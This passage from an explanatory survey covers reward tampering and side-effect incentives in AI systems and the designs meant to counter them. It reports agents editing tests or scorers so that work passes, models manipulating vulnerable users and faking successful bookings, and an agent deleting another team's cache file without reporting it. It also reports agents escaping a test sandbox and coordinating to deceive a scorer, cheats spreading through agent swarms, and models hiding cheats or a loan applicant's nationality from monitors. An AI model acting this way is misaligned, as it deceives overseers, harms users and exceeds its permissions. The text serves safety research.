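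Further experiments separated the two explanations. In one, the outer program used an ordinary reinforcement learning method to increase the total reward over a set period. The agents learned to cooperate only when that period was longer than one step. In another, there was no outer program, and the agent used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If earlier moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly sees the −0.5 that follows repeated defection and the 0 that follows repeated cooperation, which can make cooperating look just as good.

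Ten of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time after the researchers gave them a contrived start. Each agent began with one artificial memory of receiving −0.5 for defecting, and its previous move was set to "cooperate". Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. All of the agents had a discount factor of zero, so a program set to maximize only its immediate reward may still learn to act in ways that increase its later rewards.

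### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. For example, if robots rotate among identical libraries, a robot that locks an entrance has to put up with the noisy minute, and the next robot to arrive gets the quiet that follows.

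In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of learners with no outer program, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

With swapping, changing the world still benefits a learner, but that learner is a rival of the one that made the change, so the one that made it no longer looks better than the others. Swapping would presumably have much less effect if the trainer scored all the robots as one team, since the team would still gain from every locked entrance.

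### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click, and was scored on its accuracy. It could raise its score by predicting clicks better, but also by changing which readers visited the site or what they liked.

Suppose half of a site's readers click sports stories 90% of the time, and the other half divide their clicks evenly between two subjects. The best possible accuracy in predicting clicks is 70%. If the second group leaves, it rises to 90%, although the predictions for the remaining readers are no better than before.

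The simulation used two simple rules. When the recommender put article type *ŷ* at the top of the page for reader type *x*, that type's loyalty *g* and its interest *W* in the article changed as follows:

$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003$$

The program then rescaled the reader type's interests. Readers who saw articles they liked came back more often, and every reader came to like whatever was at the top of the page slightly more. The second rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

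The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, with and without population-based training. With it, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the audience changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

The rules guarantee that any recommender changes these readers, so change alone is not evidence of a revealed incentive. The evidence is that, above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below 60%, it changed them less, which suggests that a recommender has to predict readers fairly well before it can benefit from changing them. The result also depended on the audience changing faster than its interests did.

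This is another case of a system changing the world to fit its predictions. The click log was accurate and the scoring rule stayed the same, but the readers became easier to predict.

Context swapping made no significant difference here to how much the readers changed when it was combined with population-based training, and it mostly made learning harder without it. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because the copies of the site became different from one another, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience then had to serve another with different tastes. The method needs environments that stay interchangeable, and real audiences are unlikely to stay that way.

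The news site is a crude model, as its makers say, and can't show how much real recommenders change people. But the reward was the same with and without the outer program, so a designer who checked only the reward would have missed the difference. Real companies may also have outer programs without realizing it. If a company tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the most accurate, it selects for whatever raised accuracy, including changes in its readers.

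### Recommenders trained to look ahead

A recommender doesn't need an outer program if its own training already rewards it for delayed effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues examined recommenders that use reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over a long period. Such a system has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

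Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had used yet. In simulations the model estimated these changes well, so a company could in principle check for them before releasing a system. The researchers also showed that a recommender with a penalty for unwanted preference shifts could avoid manipulating users and still engage them.

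If the description to be matched is "users like what they are shown", a recommender that shifts users' preferences changes the world to fit it. The users really do like what they see, so asking whether they are satisfied wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Language models trained on approval

Recommenders influence people by choosing what to show them, while a chatbot can talk to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users in settings including a therapy-like conversation and help with bookings.

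The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. These were easier for them to discover than the delayed effects in Krueger and colleagues' tests, because users show approval during the conversation and training can credit it to what the model has just said.

Models learned to manipulate even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to it. They learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else. If manipulation raises approval among the vulnerable users from 50% to 100%, overall approval rises by only one percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook. But the model can identify many of the vulnerable users, so it gains the full 50 points in conversations with them.

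Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments include two of the four ways. In the booking setting, a model could please a user by falsely saying that a booking had gone through. The user's approval was then a false record of the service, so the model had changed the record. When a model encouraged vulnerable users in habits that were bad for them, it either forced the world to conform or corrupted the record, depending on what the designer wanted the approval to measure. The same is true of likes on social media.

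### Feedback without further training

All the learners so far changed because someone kept training them. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's behavior can change in a similar way while it is in use, after training has ended. Its input includes its earlier attempts and their results, so it can adjust what it tries next even though its weights stay fixed.

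They describe two ways this can happen. In the first, a model improves its output over several rounds. In their example, a model writing social media posts to attract engagement reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In the second, a model changes its plan after something goes wrong. For instance, a model asked to pay a bill finds too little money in the account and moves money from another account without permission to cover it.

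Both examples involve forcing. Readers do engage more and the bill is paid, but the harm lies in how the model achieved these results, which neither description mentions.

Pan and colleagues conclude that testing a model on a fixed set of questions will miss the worst of this behavior, because nothing the model writes can affect the next question. The model can't detect the incentive in such a test. To find out what the model will do in use, an evaluator has to let its actions affect its later inputs.

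### Agents that alter tests

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, can affect their surroundings more directly than a chatbot can. They often work in the same file system as the tests that judge them. A typical task supplies a broken program and a set of tests, and the agent succeeds if the program passes. The tests are the template, the log of passes and failures is the record, and the program is the agent's own work. All four ways of raising the score are then available:

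| What the agent does | What it has changed |
|---|---|
| Repairs the program | Its own work (conforming) |
| Edits a test until the broken program passes | The template |
| Makes the testing software report a pass regardless of the result | The record |
| Alters another team's files so that its own program passes | The rest of the world (forcing) |

An agent can also write a program that gives the right answers only in the cases the tests check. The program does pass the tests, and the log correctly records this, so the agent has matched a template that left out most of the job.

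*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any pass means that it cheated. This avoids the usual difficulty of having a person or another model judge whether a solution was honest.

Leading models often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. Their methods ranged from editing the tests, which changes the template, to redefining when two values count as equal, which makes the record false. Some wrote programs that fitted the altered tests and ignored the instructions. Prompt wording and access to the tests affected how often the models cheated.

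The results provide more evidence about templates and records than about forcing, because the tasks contain little else for an agent to change. The tasks are also unusual in that the only honest outcome is failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead leaves ordinary tasks solvable and plants shortcuts in them that a program can detect. These shortcuts satisfy a task's checks while violating its purpose, so the record shows a success that the agent hasn't achieved. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents shortcuts that the warning doesn't describe.

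### Deleting another team's file

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The test counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary.

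Tampering with the scorer changes the record or the template. The other two can involve forcing, and one of Gray Swan's examples clearly does. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of finished software components that teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The cache really did have more free space, as the task required, so even a tamper-proof scorer would have given the agent full marks.

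Crossing a boundary is harder to classify, because an agent that reads a file without permission has broken a rule but may have changed nothing. If it uses what it reads to do the task, it may even produce a correct program.

The published cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are considerably uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Because each rate combines all three kinds of cheating, a low score means that a model rarely forces the world to fit the description in these scenarios, but a high score could come mostly from tampering with the scorer.

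*ImpossibleBench* found in 2025 that stronger models generally cheated more, but two of the strongest models of late 2026 are near the honest end of Gray Swan's list. This shows that a model can be capable of finding these shortcuts and seldom take them, although the tests are too different to prove that a trend has reversed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive can be present without the model pursuing it. Training seems to strongly affect whether it does.

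A low rate in a test may also offer little reassurance when many agents work together. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Deceiving a scorer changes the record, while the attack affected the world outside the test, but such an attack counts as forcing only if it makes a description come true.

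### Learning from another agent's cheat

Agents that share their work don't all have to discover a shortcut for themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents cheated by passing an automated check without properly doing the task, which produced a false record of success.

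When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, so they had no example to follow. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated when working alone.

Labelling the cheat as rejected gave little protection. Most agents still copied it, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A rejected cheat still shows an agent what is possible, which may be the part it would have been least likely to discover alone.

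The habit also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different task with no earlier submissions to look at. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A single learner may take a long time to discover a rare action, but in a group only one member needs to try it. If one library robot in 256 locked its entrance and the others could read its log, they would learn the trick without having to discover it themselves. Vaid's agents spread false records. Whether forcing would spread as easily is untested, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of shortcut.

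### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. Developers could also penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of such pressure by analyzing an existing small training run that was not part of any released Google model.

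According to the passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while the features of its solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

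Suppose the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of cheats, and that there were 100 cheats at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 and not mentioned 11. At the end there would be about 126 cheats, of which the model mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement of 61%, although the number of unmentioned cheats had quadrupled.

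Google compared this with a similar run that hid the model's reasoning from the scorer. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty, not some other part of training, caused the drop.

This is a clear case of changing the record. In effect, the penalty used the model's written reasoning as the record of what it did, and compared that record with the template "the model does not cheat". The model could have raised its match score by cheating less, but it raised the score just as well by cheating more and writing about it less. Nothing suggests that the model planned this. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, and leaving out a few words is a much smaller change than learning to solve hard problems honestly.

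Developers who leave the written reasoning out of the reward have to tolerate reasoning that describes cheating, but they keep a record they can use to find it.

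## Rewards that score conduct or ignore effects on the world

A model gains nothing by rewording its reasoning if its developers leave the reasoning out of the reward. Designers can also leave out an agent's effects on other people. They can score only what the agent itself does, have someone judge each action before its results are known, or calculate the score as if the agent had left part of the world alone.

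### Paying for a quiet trolley

The library could put a sensor on the trolley and reward the robot for each minute in which the trolley makes no noise. If the trolley is noisy for *c* of the day's 600 minutes, the score is 1 − *c*/600. The robot starts at 90% and reaches 100% by moving quietly. Barring visitors doesn't raise the score, because the formula doesn't include their noise.

The room is then silent for only 80% of the day, because visitors still make 120 minutes of noise, two-thirds of the original total. That is fine if the library only wanted a considerate robot, but not if it wanted silence, since the robot has no reason even to close the door when people are chatting in the corridor.

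The designer also has to describe good conduct fully. A robot that never moves keeps its trolley quiet, so the library must also reward it for delivering books. Training the robot to copy a librarian's recorded actions avoids the need to write a full description, but the recordings don't cover every situation.

Other people can also affect a measurement of conduct. Suppose 15 of the trolley's 60 noisy minutes come from braking for visitors. Barring visitors would then raise the robot's score by 2.5 percentage points. The library could avoid this by comparing each movement with the best one available at that moment, so a careful stop scores as high as an uninterrupted run. But somebody would have to judge every action this way.

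### Approval without later rewards

In an approval scheme, an overseer (a person or a program) scores each action on how desirable it is overall, including its likely later effects. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest approval now. Its discount factor is zero, so later events don't change the credit an action gets.

The library's robot would therefore get no credit for the quiet minutes after it locks the entrance. A staff member can also approve of the robot closing the corridor door and disapprove of it locking the entrance, although both make the room quieter.

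The agent might change the record of approval itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues addressed this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, their method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, the overseer judges the other, and the agent learns only from that judgment.

The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval of every action the program might ask about:

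$$\text{observed approval}=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$$

Here δ(*s*, *k*) is the true approval of action *k* in state *s*, and *c*<sub>s′</sub> is the corruption in the state *s*′ that follows the action taken. Suppose the robot can move quietly, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever approval comes back, which has a true approval of 0. It currently does each half the time. These are the average approvals it sees:

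| Training method | Moving quietly | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, the button raises both averages by 5, so moving quietly keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that under this assumption, tampering does not change the average training update.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and agents could push or throw the blocks. The approval results below are for policy-gradient agents:

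| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate was probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from using approval without later rewards. Agents trained that way stopped seeking out the blocks but still used them when they happened to pass them, and decoupling removed most of that remaining use. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

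The approval in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the overseer was unusually well informed. The assumption about tampering is also strong. If the robot persuaded the staff that locked libraries are the best kind, it would raise their approval only of locking the entrance, and decoupling would not cancel that out.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step *i*, the agent learns to maximize

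$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. All the agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and none from rewards it later collects.

Farquhar and colleagues analyze this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate reward, the approval and the state that the action immediately affects. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer or by doing anything that earns reward immediately. For example, if a loud hiss silenced the visitors within the same minute, the robot would gain from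 that minute's point unless disapproval outweighed it.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. In effect, it chose an easy template for its own work. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but their programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

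In the second setting, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It almost never set off the monitor, and it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

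The monitor apparently did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analyzed the released data from neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

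An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty finding it.

The agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's, because at each step it can find a better action than the expert's. If the approval is based on the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

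### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. They could instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, or ask a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market. They could also simulate the rest of the task. At the other end of the range, they wait and base the reward on what happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

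In one version of the loan test, the approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model in training learned to sway this copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. The library would have the same problem if staff judged an action by how quiet the room was an hour later.

Selecting among trained agents could also make results count again, as the outer program did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If the library trained several robots on approval and kept the one with the quietest room, it would favor any robot that happened to lock the entrance.

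MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming test, the model could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough to judge, since a single action called "manage the reading room today" could include locking the entrance.

Real overseers will often be trained models, which make mistakes. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with models trained to predict intended behavior and cheating. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent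 might become competent, start cheating, or both.

### Answers that nobody reads

An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions, so it affects the world through people who act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The oracle makes a forecast *o* of some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit.
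2. Usually, the system gives the oracle no reward and ends its episode, and only then do people read the forecast.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic scorer waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the system hides the forecast and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The oracle's best forecast is the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the answer. The forecast can't affect *F* in that case, so the influence term from the earlier analysis of scoring rules is zero.

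Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, the profit became 0.7 times the original amount plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned to predict profits when nobody read the forecasts, but its error on the forecasts people read never disappeared. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and earns 7.8 after people read it. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

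In the earlier election example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 56% for the candidate, who would then get 47% and lose. The oracle gains nothing from this, but its forecast still changes the winner.

People who want a warning often want to know what would happen if the forecast were never made. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acts on them.

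The design restricts which questions people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the scorer will have nothing to check the answer against. People also can't put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which they read the second one's answer. If the system hides 1% of answers, only one question in 100 trains the oracle on average, and people must do without the hidden answer even when it matters.

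Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This reduces what the oracle can do with an answer, but doesn't reduce its reason to exploit one. In the earlier bank-run example, a "yes" or "no" would still be enough to decide whether the bank survives.

In other designs, the system only assumes that its answers are hidden. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictor to assume that its answer will have no effect, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. If that assumption contradicts what the predictor has learned, any probability may appear valid. The paper suggests having a second copy of the predictor estimate whether showing people the answer would do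 harm.

### Forecasts for people who will read them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false. Heitzig would let answers influence the world, because people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them, but is concerned about the choice an oracle has in cases like the bank run, where any of several forecasts would come true if the oracle made it.

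Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule. For a simple question where higher forecasts lead to higher results, the range runs from what would happen without any information to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. In the company example, the forecasts would rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and approach 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the range may not be very useful. Heitzig describes a startup for which forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. A version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would give a range of at least 10% to 90%. The oracle also has to know how people would react to every possible answer, whereas a counterfactual oracle only has to know what would happen if people saw no answer.

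In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues change how the predictor is trained instead of the question it is asked. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and what happens after people use its forecasts affects neither its training nor which later versions the developers keep. This goes further than a stop-gradient, which doesn't restrict how developers choose between versions.

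Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite a guardrail that withholds risky answers. One assumption is that such predictors are rare to begin with, because causing the harm would take coordinated errors across many questions. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also give only a list of requirements for one major component, the program that would turn ordinary text into a dataset separating facts from what people have claimed.

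### Removing the path through the visitors

Other designs apply the same idea to agents that act. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt set out a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). In a causal graph of the reading room, one path runs from the robot's action through the trolley's noise to the match score, and another runs from the action through the visitors to the score. An ordinary reward credits the robot for changes along both paths.

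The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the action to the visitors. The arrow from the visitors to the score stays, so their noise still counts, but the calculation uses the noise they would have made if the robot had taken some default action *ā*. If *c*(*a*) is the trolley's noise after action *a*, and *w*(*ā*) is the visitors' noise after the default action, the score is

$$J_{\text{path}}(a)=1-\frac{c(a)+w(\bar a)}{600}$$

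With "carries on as before" as the default, *w*(*ā*) is always 120 minutes:

| What the robot does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 70% | 70% |
| Moves quietly | 80% | 80% |
| Bars visitors | 90% | 70% |
| Moves quietly and bars visitors | 100% | 80% |

Barring visitors now earns the robot no reward. Unlike the trolley sensor, this score can still reward the robot for reducing other noise, for example by shutting a window when the street is loud.

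Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the protected part of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it on purpose. People's political beliefs are one example. A designer who removes the agent's incentive to change those beliefs doesn't have to decide which ones it should encourage.

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the path, so it goes the long way.

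When the researchers made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. The agent doesn't push people in to clear that path, but it will use the path if it is already clear.

### No reason to interfere, and no reason not to

In the table, a quiet robot scores 80% whether or not it locks the entrance. Removing the path takes away the reward for barring visitors but adds no penalty for doing so.

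Suppose the robot has two ways to make less noise. Padded wheels would remove 50 of the trolley's 60 noisy minutes. Working from the carpeted entrance would remove all 60, but the trolley would block the door. The path-specific score is 78.3% with padded wheels and 80% at the entrance, so the robot works from the entrance. Visitors then can't get in, even though the robot isn't trying to keep them out.

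The robot would have a reason to leave visitors alone only if its reward fell when it turned them away. Any penalty of more than about 1.7 percentage points would make the padded wheels the better choice. Penalties for an agent's impact on the world work on this principle.

Without a penalty, the method is safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they note that the articles readers find most interesting might happen to be the ones that radicalize them, in which case a recommender could do harm just by predicting clicks well.

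Their second experiment shows this problem. They used the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' work, where readers come to like whatever they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender gain from readers' loyalty. To compare recommenders, the outer program scored each one using the interests readers would have had without its influence.

Over 100 runs, this slowed the change in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Moving recommenders between copies of the site, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced the change at first but eventually increased it. Interests still changed under the path-specific objective, and they changed somewhat even when recommendations were random. The rules of the simulation made readers' interests unstable, so removing the incentive to change them couldn't keep them stable.

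### What the designer has to know

Closing the corridor door and locking the entrance both reduce noise by changing where visitors can be heard. If the library removes every path through visitors, the robot loses its reward for the helpful act of closing the door as well as for the harmful act of locking the entrance. To keep the reward for closing the door, the designer has to draw the people in the corridor separately from those trying to enter, and decide that only the path through the second group is illegitimate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

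Once the designer has marked visitors as delicate, the method covers ways of removing them that nobody thought of, such as turning off the heating. But it doesn't protect anyone the designer didn't mark. For example, if the street is noisy, the robot might still gain by getting the police to close it.

Calculating the score also requires a causal model. When the robot locks the entrance, nobody can observe the noise visitors would have made if it had been open. Experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three approximations: simulating a trusted default policy, estimating how the delicate state changes by itself, or holding it at its starting value.

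Small errors in the estimate may do little harm. If the library estimated the visitors' noise at 100 minutes instead of 120, every path-specific score in the table would rise by 3.3 points and the robot would make the same choices. The estimate matters more when the value of an action depends on the delicate state. In the ice cream example, the short way is worth either 10 or 0, depending on where the model places the person.

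The estimate also must not depend on what the agent did. Suppose the library used each day's actual visitor noise as the next day's estimate. A robot that locked the entrance on Monday would still score 70% that day, but on Tuesday it would start from 90%. If its training counted both days' scores, it would again have a reason to lock the entrance.

Approval schemes don't need an explicit causal model, but they rely on the overseer's understanding of cause and effect. A staff member might approve of a stern "quiet please" sign without realizing it will drive readers away. The robot would keep putting up signs, because the empty chairs never affect its reward. Staff could correct the mistake by looking at the results, but the more closely their approval follows the results, the more the scheme resembles ordinary reinforcement learning.

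## Penalties for changing the world, and what to compare it with

The path-specific score gave the library's robot no reason to lock the entrance, but no reason to leave it open either. Designers can supply that reason by keeping the match score and subtracting a charge for side effects:

$$\text{reward}=\text{match score}-\lambda\times(\text{change from the baseline})$$

The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. The designer has to choose both and decide how to measure change.

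### A charge for each lost visit

The simplest charge counts something the library already cares about. Barring visitors adds 20 percentage points to the match score. If it also prevents 200 visits, a charge of 0.1 point a visit cancels the gain, and a higher charge turns it into a loss. The same division gives a break-even charge for anything else the robot might do:

| What the robot does | Gain in match score | Visits prevented | Break-even charge per visit |
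|---|---|---|---|
| Bars all visitors | 20 points | 200 | 0.1 |
| Turns away the 20 loudest visitors | 10 points | 20 | 0.5 |
| Puts up a "quiet please" sign | 8 points | 10 | 0.8 |
| Moves quietly, but blocks an aisle for longer | 10 points | 2 | 5 |

With a penalty of 0.05 points per visit, the robot still gains 10 points by locking the entrance. At 0.2, it leaves the entrance open but turns away the loudest visitors. At 1, it turns nobody away, but it also gives up the sign, which the staff might have liked. At 6, even moving quietly loses the robot more points than it gains, so it goes back to rattling its trolley.

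A small penalty is enough when the robot has little to gain. A penalty of 0.01 point per visit would have made the robot that blocked the entrance by accident choose the padded wheels instead.

This penalty discourages only changes to the things it counts. If the robot turned off the heating, people might still come in but leave after a minute, and the number of visits would stay the same. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three general measures of change that don't require a list of everything worth protecting.

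### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charged an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is γ<sup>N</sup>, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, it is zero. The charge compares the current state *s* with the baseline state *s*′ and averages the losses over all the states in the set *S*:

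$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.904. An action that makes the route two steps longer lowers this by 0.018, while an action that permanently closes the route lowers it by the full 0.904.

Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Their penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. On a scale where 0 is the shorter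 route and 1 is the longer one, agents with no penalty and agents with the older measure scored 0, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

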